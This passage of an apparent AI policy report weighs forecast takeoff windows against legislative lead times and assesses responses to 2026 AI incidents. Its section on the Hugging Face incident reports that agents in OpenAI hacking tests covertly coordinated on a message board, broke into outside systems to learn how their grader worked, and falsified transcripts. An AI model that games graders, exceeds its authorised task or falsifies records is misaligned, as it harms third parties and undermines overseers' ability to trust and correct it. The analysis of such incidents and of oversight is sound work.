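| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing research speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
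| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of the methods rely on information from Anthropic or METR's study of it. The first method also relies on the group's own model. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They then filtered the same model to fit the surprising result and got February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

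ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, gives the group's median for TED-AI as July 2027. That is five months after the February date for a superhuman AI researcher. This gap is only a rough guide, since the two dates may come from different versions of the model, and the difference between two medians need not equal the typical gap. The forecasters' overall judgments are less abrupt. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent, so some of them expect it later than that.

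Changing one assumption can move the TED-AI date by more than a year and a half. ronbodkin adapted the model to separate two kinds of research taste. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at full scale, which AI can practise because it soon learns the answer. The second is judging whether a better score reflects anything people want, which is much harder to check. In the main version, AI improves at the second a sixth as fast as at the first, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If AI improves equally fast at both, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which is some reason to take the slower version seriously.

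Other forecasts cover different parts of the window. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) offers a guess of three months to a year and a half between full automation of research engineering and full automation of AI research. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it had appeared by the end of 2028.

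Academic researchers have given far later dates. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which would leave two decades after the Hugging Face incident. But the researchers answered in 2023, and their median was thirteen years earlier than the median in the 2022 survey.

The next table combines the three starting dates with three of the end dates. Early 2028 means February 2028 here. Every figure in the last row starts from February 2027, so two of them combine forecasts by different people.

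| Window opens | TED-AI, July 2027 | Superintelligence, early 2028 | TED-AI, February 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards, May 2025 | 26 months | 33 months | 45 months |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 12 months | 19 months | 31 months |
| Automated AI research, February 2027 | 5 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The longest window is nine times the shortest. The starting date greatly affects whether institutions have had a fair chance to learn, but somebody who starts drafting a law in December 2026 has 7, 14 or 26 months, depending on the end date, whichever event opened the window. All three end dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much time one way of slowing it down would add.

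### Which rules could be ready in time?

Rules can take longer than the response window if work on them starts early enough. To recognise a danger (D) and get a rule obeyed (L) within a window W, institutions need a head start of

H = D + L − W.

If H is negative, institutions can wait for the danger to appear and still finish in time. The table uses an assumed recognition time of six months, as in the opening example. Each L comes from a law or treaty discussed earlier, except the figure for an emergency order, which is a generous guess. All times are in months.

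| Measure | L | Head start, 6-month window | Head start, 2-year window | Head start, 8-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| Narrow statute after a shock (USA PATRIOT Act) | 1.5 | 1.5 | none | none |
| Contested statute after a shock (Volcker Rule) | 82 | 82 | 64 | none |
| Light ordinary statute (SB 53) | 23 | 23 | 5 | none |
| Strict ordinary statute (AI Act, last duties) | 102 | 102 | 84 | 12 |
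| Narrow treaty after a shock (Early Notification) | 6 | 6 | none | none |
| Treaty on safety standards (Nuclear Safety) | 61 | 61 | 43 | none |
| Treaty on industrial pollution (Minamata) | 102 | 102 | 84 | 12 |

If the window is six months, every measure arrives late, even an emergency order, because institutions take the whole six months to recognise the danger. A shock that everybody sees at once could cut this recognition delay, D, to almost nothing and reduce the head start each measure needs by up to six months. The emergency order and the narrow statute would then fit within the window, and a treaty like the one on nuclear accidents would enter into force on its last day.

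Emergency orders can seem misleadingly fast, because an official can issue one only if the law already allows it. The American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, using a power Congress had given it decades earlier. It had not grounded the aircraft after the first crash, more than four months before, so most of the delay was in D.

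On 30 November 2026, Amodei was still asking for a federal power to block dangerous AI models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the idea but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing the risks is still immature. If Congress took as long to pass such a law as it takes to pass an ordinary statute, an emergency order under it would take that long plus a month.

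Monitoring can also miss a short window. If officials assess AI once a year, a six-month window that starts at a random time has an even chance of opening and closing between assessments. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

Whether a two-year window is long enough depends mostly on the type of rule. Narrow measures can be completed in that time, and a light law like SB 53 needs a head start of only five months, or none after an obvious shock. Rules that make companies change how they build things need three and a half to seven years. Chan and colleagues likewise expect that safeguards that take years to establish will come too late if work on them starts only once extremely advanced AI exists.

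Work on some rules began before the window opened. If it opened in May 2025, Californian legislators had already been working on AI safety bills for fifteen months, and SB 53 took effect a little over seven months later. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply within three months, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act four years earlier. But neither set of rules lets officials halt an internal training run as readily as the aviation regulator could ground aircraft.

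Even with eight years, the mercury treaty and the last duties of the AI Act would each be a year late. The Volcker Rule would finish with eight months to spare, too little to correct a serious mistake. A law as light as SB 53 could go through the cycle three times, which is closer to the trial and error that optimists have in mind.

Jurkovic names only three actors that could impose an aggressive slowdown within six to twelve months. The companies could agree to one without government involvement. California could pass a law or issue an executive order. The federal government might act after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California is probably the hardest to judge. Its laws can take effect as soon as the governor signs them, but only if two thirds of each chamber vote for that, and companies would resist a pause much harder than they resisted SB 53.

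### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To convey how fast that would feel to the people who had to govern it, they imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 taking place in the decade after 1925.

If the century after 1925 were compressed into a decade, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925, and people would walk on the moon less than four years later. The Second World War would last about seven months, and thirty newly independent states would write constitutions within a year.

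On this schedule, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. After that, the world has more than one nuclear close call a year. The Cuban missile crisis takes place in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

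If everything sped up tenfold, only the dates would change. The superpowers would agree on the hotline 24 days after the Cuban Missile Crisis and sign the test ban a few days later. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would not speed up in step with technology. People would still need time to read, argue, sleep and change their minds, and many institutions have fixed schedules. They compare this to living through the century at its real pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

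If nuclear weapons had developed ten times as fast while diplomats worked at their real speed, the United States and the Soviet Union would have had their October 1962 arsenals, almost 29,000 warheads in total, by April 1947. Diplomats were still arguing about the Baruch Plan then. The thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and a letter that took twelve hours to arrive would have used up more than a third of that time.

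Haste would also have changed what people decided. On the first day of the real crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike on Cuba, and they took several days to settle on a naval blockade. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

Official schedules can cause delays even when everyone is in a hurry. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Congress could shorten a notice period more easily than the time a committee needs to understand the evidence.

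If technology advanced ten times faster than before, the 23 months that SB 53 took would contain about 19 years of progress at the old pace. The 102 months that the AI Act took would contain 85 years of progress, equivalent to starting a law with the technology of 1925 and finishing it with that of 2010.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help people make better decisions faster, but they still think human brains and institutional schedules would limit the pace. Letting AI draft the rules, settle the details and check compliance might shorten L a great deal. But legislators would then be relying on AI to regulate AI, which is unwise until they have good reason to trust it.

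Their tenfold figure is a forecast and could easily be wrong. It depends on AI researchers becoming so numerous that total research effort grows far faster than it does now. They also expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development.

### Where defence can keep up

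The window could be longer than the forecasts suggest. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could be superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Physical bottlenecks could delay the use of even a generally superhuman system. Better defences would also lengthen the window, because an attacker would need a more capable AI to overpower institutions.

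Computer security is the most hopeful case. An AI that can find a flaw in a program can often fix it too, and a software company can use the AI before releasing the program. Attack and defence could then both move at the speed of AI. Chan and colleagues add that new capabilities could make the world more stable in fields where defenders have the advantage.

Getting people to install software fixes is the slow part. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but the attack still disrupted hospitals across England two months later because many computers did not have the fix. Chan and colleagues cite Murphy and Stone (2025), who worry about organisations that depend on old software and are slow to update it. AI could write fixes in seconds without helping these organisations much.

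Hacking is a narrow skill that AI acquires early, so it may give institutions useful practice with dangerous systems. But it is also one of the few narrow skills that could be decisive by itself, if defenders fell far enough behind.

Biology is less encouraging. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved less than 1 percent of that time.

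The order in which abilities arrive could make this worse. Chan and colleagues worry that models capable of helping with biological weapons will appear before safeguards against misuse are good enough. A company can protect its own model, as Anthropic did in May 2025, but it can't protect one that somebody else gives away. Edwards and Emberson found in May 2026 that openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones overall, though the lag in biology may be longer. If it is also about four months, a comparable model could be free to download seven months before a vaccine developed at the speed of Moderna's was ready.

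## How quickly did institutions respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to an ideal warning incident, a visible but survivable failure that could prompt institutions to act before a worse one. AI agents did something alarming that nobody had asked them to do, the damage was small, and the company responsible let outsiders investigate. Governments and companies had four and a half months to respond by early December. That is long enough to see how soon they recognised the problem and whether they had begun to write rules, but too short to judge a whole legislative cycle.

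### What the agents did

OpenAI started the hacking tests on 8 July with tens of thousands of supposedly isolated agents, some of which got impossible tasks by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in five days. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information that might help the others.

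Most of this effort went into fooling the automated grader. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the grader would also check their methods. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90 percent of those active on the board at the time took part. A few refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the grader never checked how an agent had found the answer, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

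The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and copied some of its private test material to a public page. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later took control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its systems but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

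Agents tried to falsify the records of their own work, which is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone hoping to learn from such incidents. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked. The agents were trying to deceive the grader, not people, but investigators depend on the same transcripts.

The investigation was independent but narrow. Its three authors spent six days at OpenAI and focused on one week in July. They did not examine the earlier warning signs in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the authors reported that, apart from what they noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

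Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned against dismissing the incident because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He thought a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote this in September, so that period runs from March to September 2027, or 8 to 14 months after the break-in. He gave no calculation for this estimate, which is best read as the judgment of someone who sees unreleased models every day and has a commercial interest in how governments respond.

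### Eight weeks before the public knew

In late May, during training, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff rebuilt the affected system, unintentionally erasing the board. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the board was. They let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

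Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the alarm to the attack the next day and announced the link on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, adds that Hugging Face had itself ended the attack by then, with help from a freely available Chinese model.

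About eight weeks passed between the first sign OpenAI staff noticed and the announcement. Much of that delay was avoidable. OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. When the company later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI executives may also have had earlier warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that they had brushed aside internal safety concerns months before.

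### The responses, by date

The table counts days from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

| Date | Response | Days | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 2 | few; they cite the incident |
| 28 July | AI companies' employees call for tools to pace AI | 7 | fear of automated AI research |
| By 30 July | OpenAI pauses some model training | 9 at most | abilities of its next model |
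| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 36 | none |
| September | Anthropic promises to admit permanent outside evaluators | 42–71 | faster AI research, incidents of its own |
| 21 September | Heads of state and government call for control of frontier models | 62 | warnings from scientists and executives |
| 25 September | The United States and China agree on a channel for AI incidents | 66 | a summit and earlier economic talks |
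| 29 September | AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 70 | other safety failures |
| 9 November | Six governments and ten companies sign the Paris Call | 111 | earlier AI summits |
| 23 November | The UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework within a year | 125 | earlier UN work, evidence of faster progress |

None of these steps had created a new legal duty by the end of November.

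The employees' statement is the easiest to mistake for a response to the incident. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out a week after OpenAI's announcement with more than 1,200 signatures from people at competing companies, and it now lists 1,386. That many signatures are hard to collect in a week, so the organisers had probably started before the announcement. The text does not mention Hugging Face. The signatories feared that automated research could push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing it. The incident may have persuaded some of them to sign, and it gave journalists a reason to notice the statement.

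OpenAI's own changes have the clearest connection to the incident. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, and he began to talk about pacing AI so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

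These changes in how an organisation works are part of institutional learning. But a company can undo them as quickly as it made them, and outsiders might not find out. The same is true of Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic cancelled one of the planned checks while METR was assessing the company that autumn.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is the best evidence that governments recognised the problem quickly. The statement, published by the President of Finland, was signed by twenty-two leaders representing twenty countries and the European Commission, but not the United States or China. They referred to AI systems that had got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They wanted mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and an international institution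 that could set standards and verify compliance. However, they asked UN members only to "explore" creating the institution.

In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He thought heads of state had recognised for the first time that companies could not manage the risks alone. He called the proposals for inspectors and a new institution excellent first steps but said binding oversight was urgent. He also warned governments against shielding the companies from liability in return.

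Fewer governments signed the more detailed text that followed, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The six were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and all except France had backed the September statement. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The last promise adds little where a government has no such standards. The declaration remained open to new signatories.

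Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His deadline falls in November 2027, which would be fast for a treaty but later than the dates several forecasts give for decisive AI.

### The American government's response

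OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord at a meeting with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The one-page accord contains no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

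The US channel with China may matter more, because it could help the two rivals avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Both governments announced it after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington and planned a separate dialogue on AI risks for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The channel was announced 66 days after OpenAI's announcement, while the 1963 hotline agreement came almost eight months after the Cuban missile crisis ended. But the hotline agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, and the link was working about ten weeks later. The AI channel was still an intention, and the Chinese statement had few details.

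It is also unclear how much the events of July influenced the decision to open the US–China AI incident reporting channel. Economic officials from the two countries had met in New York before the summit and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

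Some federal measures that look like responses to the July incident came before it. In early June, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. Around the same time, two members of the House released a draft of a broad federal AI law, and Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported all three. The June order also created a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws, according to CGTN (2026).

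### How far did the bills get?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. Members of Congress can seldom write a bill from scratch in two days, so Lieu and Moran probably had the idea or a draft beforehand. Other proposals followed in the autumn.

| Proposal | Main content | Stage |
|---|---|---|
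| Lieu and Moran | a working off switch for the most powerful models | introduced 23 July |
| Khanna | a ban on self-improving AI until safeguards exist; a licensing agency | announced in September |
| Sanders and Casar | a ban on recursive self-improvement | proposed |
| Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | tests by government-assigned evaluators; incident reports; liability | proposed |
| Kelly | official hazard levels for AI, with safeguards for each | proposed framework |
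| California expert report | continuous audits; state power to shut down a dangerous model | advice to the governor |

Ro Khanna's bill is the most ambitious. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would place auditors inside every frontier laboratory, require licences to train and release models, and punish employees who disable safeguards. As of 29 September, Khanna had shared only a summary of the bill and had not introduced it. Senator Mark Kelly's framework has the tightest deadline and would give federal agencies six months to publish their standards.

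*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes the other proposals in the table. On 30 November, Karen Kornbluh wrote that members of Congress and governors had begun to write a new approach, but she named no measure that had passed. She campaigns for stricter rules, so she had good reason to mention one. Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to introduce them again.

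If the AI Kill Switch Act took 23 months, as SB 53 did, companies would have to comply from June 2028. A federal law that took 17 months, as the Oil Pollution Act did, would be signed in December 2027. Both dates fall after the period in which Amodei feared that agents could take over the internet.

California could be faster. When Governor Newsom last asked experts for advice on frontier AI, he signed SB 53 just over three months after their final report. The new report's proposals go much further than SB 53, however, so companies would have much more reason to fight them. The proposals would make companies prove they can shut their models down, have state-licensed auditors oversee the largest laboratories continuously, and let the state order a shutdown.

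The proposals also differ in how well they address what went wrong in July. An off switch would have done little to prevent the break-in, because OpenAI took eleven days to notice the runs and was able to stop them once it did. A ban on recursive self-improvement may be a good idea for other reasons, but the agents at Hugging Face were taking a test rather than designing their successors. The bill by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy seems closer to the problem. It would require incident reports, and outside testers would examine a model before broad internal use as well as before release. Even these requirements might have missed a research model that was still being tested.

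State legislators had an easier starting point because some had already passed laws. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the recent incidents a "warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

### The restriction on Anthropic in June

The most forceful American action of 2026 came before the Hugging Face incident. On 12 June Anthropic received an order to suspend access to two of its leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. It had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. To ensure compliance, Anthropic turned both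 models off for every customer, including Americans.

The Commerce Department used its power over exports. Anthropic described the order as an "export controls directive" that cited national security authorities, and the government did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement ending the restriction gives a better idea of the legal basis. It said that exports and "deemed" exports of the models no longer needed a licence, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A company makes a deemed export when it shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022.

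Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards in the meantime, which suggests officials were worried about people getting around the original ones.

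The episode shows that the American government can take a leading model off the market within days of its release. The Associated Press article *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the action the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. The legal power already existed, as it did for the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, so L was close to zero.

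The order is a poor model for controlling dangerous AI, though. It restricted who could use the models but left Anthropic free to train the next ones. A similar order would have had little effect on the model that led the July attack, because that model had no customers to cut off. Officials gave no public reasons that a court or a rival expert could examine, and every customer lost access because of a concern about some of them. The officials' motives are also open to doubt. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). No general rule remained once Lutnick withdrew the controls. By the definition used here, the restriction was a reaction and not institutional learning.

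### Quick to recognise, slow to bind

One can read the autumn of 2026 as proof that institutions now respond within weeks. Twenty governments said publicly that AI companies needed mandatory testing, two months after an incident that hurt nobody. The leading companies accepted outside evaluators in principle, and the two most powerful states agreed to tell each other about accidents. By contrast, the nuclear powers took more than four years after the 1954 Bikini test to open formal negotiations on a test ban.

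The other reading is that institutions made promises that nobody can enforce. Companies signed an accord that is not enforceable in court, governments asked one another to explore creating an institution, and Congress passed no legislation in response. Kornbluh adds that the government's AI testing centre runs a voluntary programme on about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

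Both readings are accurate. The first describes recognition (D), and the second describes everything that has to follow it (L). The opening example allowed six months for recognition. If two months is more realistic after a visible incident, every rule can start four months sooner. With a two-year window, a light law like SB 53 would then need a head start of one month instead of five. Quick recognition hardly matters for strict rules like the AI Act, which would still need a head start of 80 months.

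Even the claim about D needs a qualification, because the US government, which has the most power over these companies, may not have recognised the danger at all. Recognition, as defined earlier, ends when a government accepts that it needs a new rule, which Norway, Canada and Germany did in September. But according to Kornbluh, Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Individual members of Congress disagree with him. One of them, Gottheimer, cited incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic and asked for mandatory rules two weeks after OpenAI's announcement (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). For the federal government as a whole, though, D had not ended by December.

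Four and a half months is also too short a time to judge lawmaking. Congress had not passed an oil spill law that soon after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, though it eventually passed a strong one. It is fairer to criticize how institutions used the powers and drafts they already had. For example, Congress could have taken up the draft federal law from June and required the companies to report incidents, which several of them had just promised to do.

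### Soares's argument about warning shots

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that such incidents would probably change little. His essay *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* used the COVID-19 pandemic as a test. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and whether or not it came from a laboratory, it showed what an escaped virus could do. Yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which some laboratories make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares thought a ban should have been much easier than restricting AI, because only a small group of scientists wanted to continue the research and no large industry depended on it. Since governments had not managed even that, he saw little reason to expect them to restrict AI.

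Later events partly support him. In May 2025 Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This was a real restriction, but it came more than five years after the pandemic began and covered only one country's public money. With a similar delay after July 2026, the first such restriction on AI would come in the second half of 2031.

Much of what happened in 2026 also fits his argument. The commercial pressure he described was visible on 29 September, when OpenAI was launching products designed to make AI more independent while companies were signing the accord in Washington. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave the same explanation, that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

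The response was still larger than the COVID comparison would suggest for an incident that killed nobody. This may be partly because the cause was clear. OpenAI admitted responsibility within ten days and published a detailed account, while scientists still argue about where COVID came from. The experts also behaved differently. Many virologists defended gain-of-function research, but the heads of leading AI companies said that AI might have to slow down, and their chief scientists signed a statement asking for the means to do it. Soares gives little weight to the possibility that people who profit from a technology might ask for limits on it, though they may not support a particular law that costs them money.

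The incident was also much milder than the shocks that have usually produced strict laws. A worse one might well lead Congress to act, and Jurkovic expects that a failure ten times as severe would. But if Amodei is right about how quickly the agents' abilities are growing, the next incident large enough to produce a binding rule could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage before anyone starts writing the rule.

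## Can the available time be lengthened, or the learning done in advance?

The forecasts that leave institutions only months assume that AI companies go as fast as they can. Companies and governments can affect takeoff speed by choosing how many chips to use for AI research and which models may take part in it, though the speed also depends on things nobody chooses, such as how quickly good ideas run out. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls the ability to hold AI back when safety requires it "capability restraint", and distinguishes it from knowing how to build AI safely and from being able to judge the risk.

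Pacing lengthens the response window, W. Better preparation shortens D, the time institutions need to recognise a danger, or L, the time they then need to get a rule obeyed. Institutions can also prepare by doing some of the work that L covers before the danger appears, as the test-ban negotiators did in the years before the Cuban missile crisis. A month gained either way is equally useful, but pacing is far more controversial because it costs companies money and may help their rivals.

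### Amodei's proposals

When people proposed slowing AI in 2023, Dario Amodei saw no good use for the extra time. That year's models could barely deceive or hack, and he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the current models. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend.

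He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that someone could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements are legally difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with China while keeping their export controls.

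Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for a federal law. Its most specific new element is a waiting period during which a company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve later models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people taking part or understanding what happens. He doesn't object to AI writing code to filter data, which companies have relied on for years.

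Anthropic has taken smaller steps without waiting for a law. As an experiment, it will not use a new frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days after training. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

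### How much time do waiting periods buy?

Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the effect. The first two columns of delays come from Lifland and the last from Gould and Bostock.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
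| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

The delays are short because the company continues its research during the wait, using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. If each new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 60-day wait delays research by ten days, because researchers using the old model do what would have taken 50 days with the new one. If the new model would have doubled their speed, the same wait delays research by 30 days. Under these simple assumptions, no single wait can delay research by more than its own length, so a delay of 126 days has to build up over several generations of models.

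This also explains most of the differences in the table. More generations come before superintelligence than before the full automation of AI research, so more waits add up. The 126-day estimate is for a 60-day wait, while Lifland's ranges cover waits of up to 90 days. Lifland also generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement, however small. His figures are medians of wide distributions.

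Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a cruder estimate of how much time the 14-day wait would add. He assumed that six more generations would take AI beyond anyone's control and that no progress would happen during each wait, which gives 84 days. He considered this a pitiful offer from a company that might destroy the world. The modelled 37 days are less than half of that.

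Anthropic's pretraining delay adds even less time. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he suspects the model's estimate is slightly low. During the delay, researchers can keep looking for better algorithms and improving existing models, then use what they learn when the training run starts. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about how much the delay sets Anthropic back, but a company can lose a good part of its lead without giving the rest of the world much extra time.

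None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. In the fastest forecast discussed earlier, someone who starts drafting a law in December 2026 has seven months before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. A 60- to 90-day waiting period would extend that to between ten and a half months and a year, but a law as light as SB 53 takes 23 months. The waiting period would also need its own law unless companies adopted it voluntarily or officials found an existing power that covered it.

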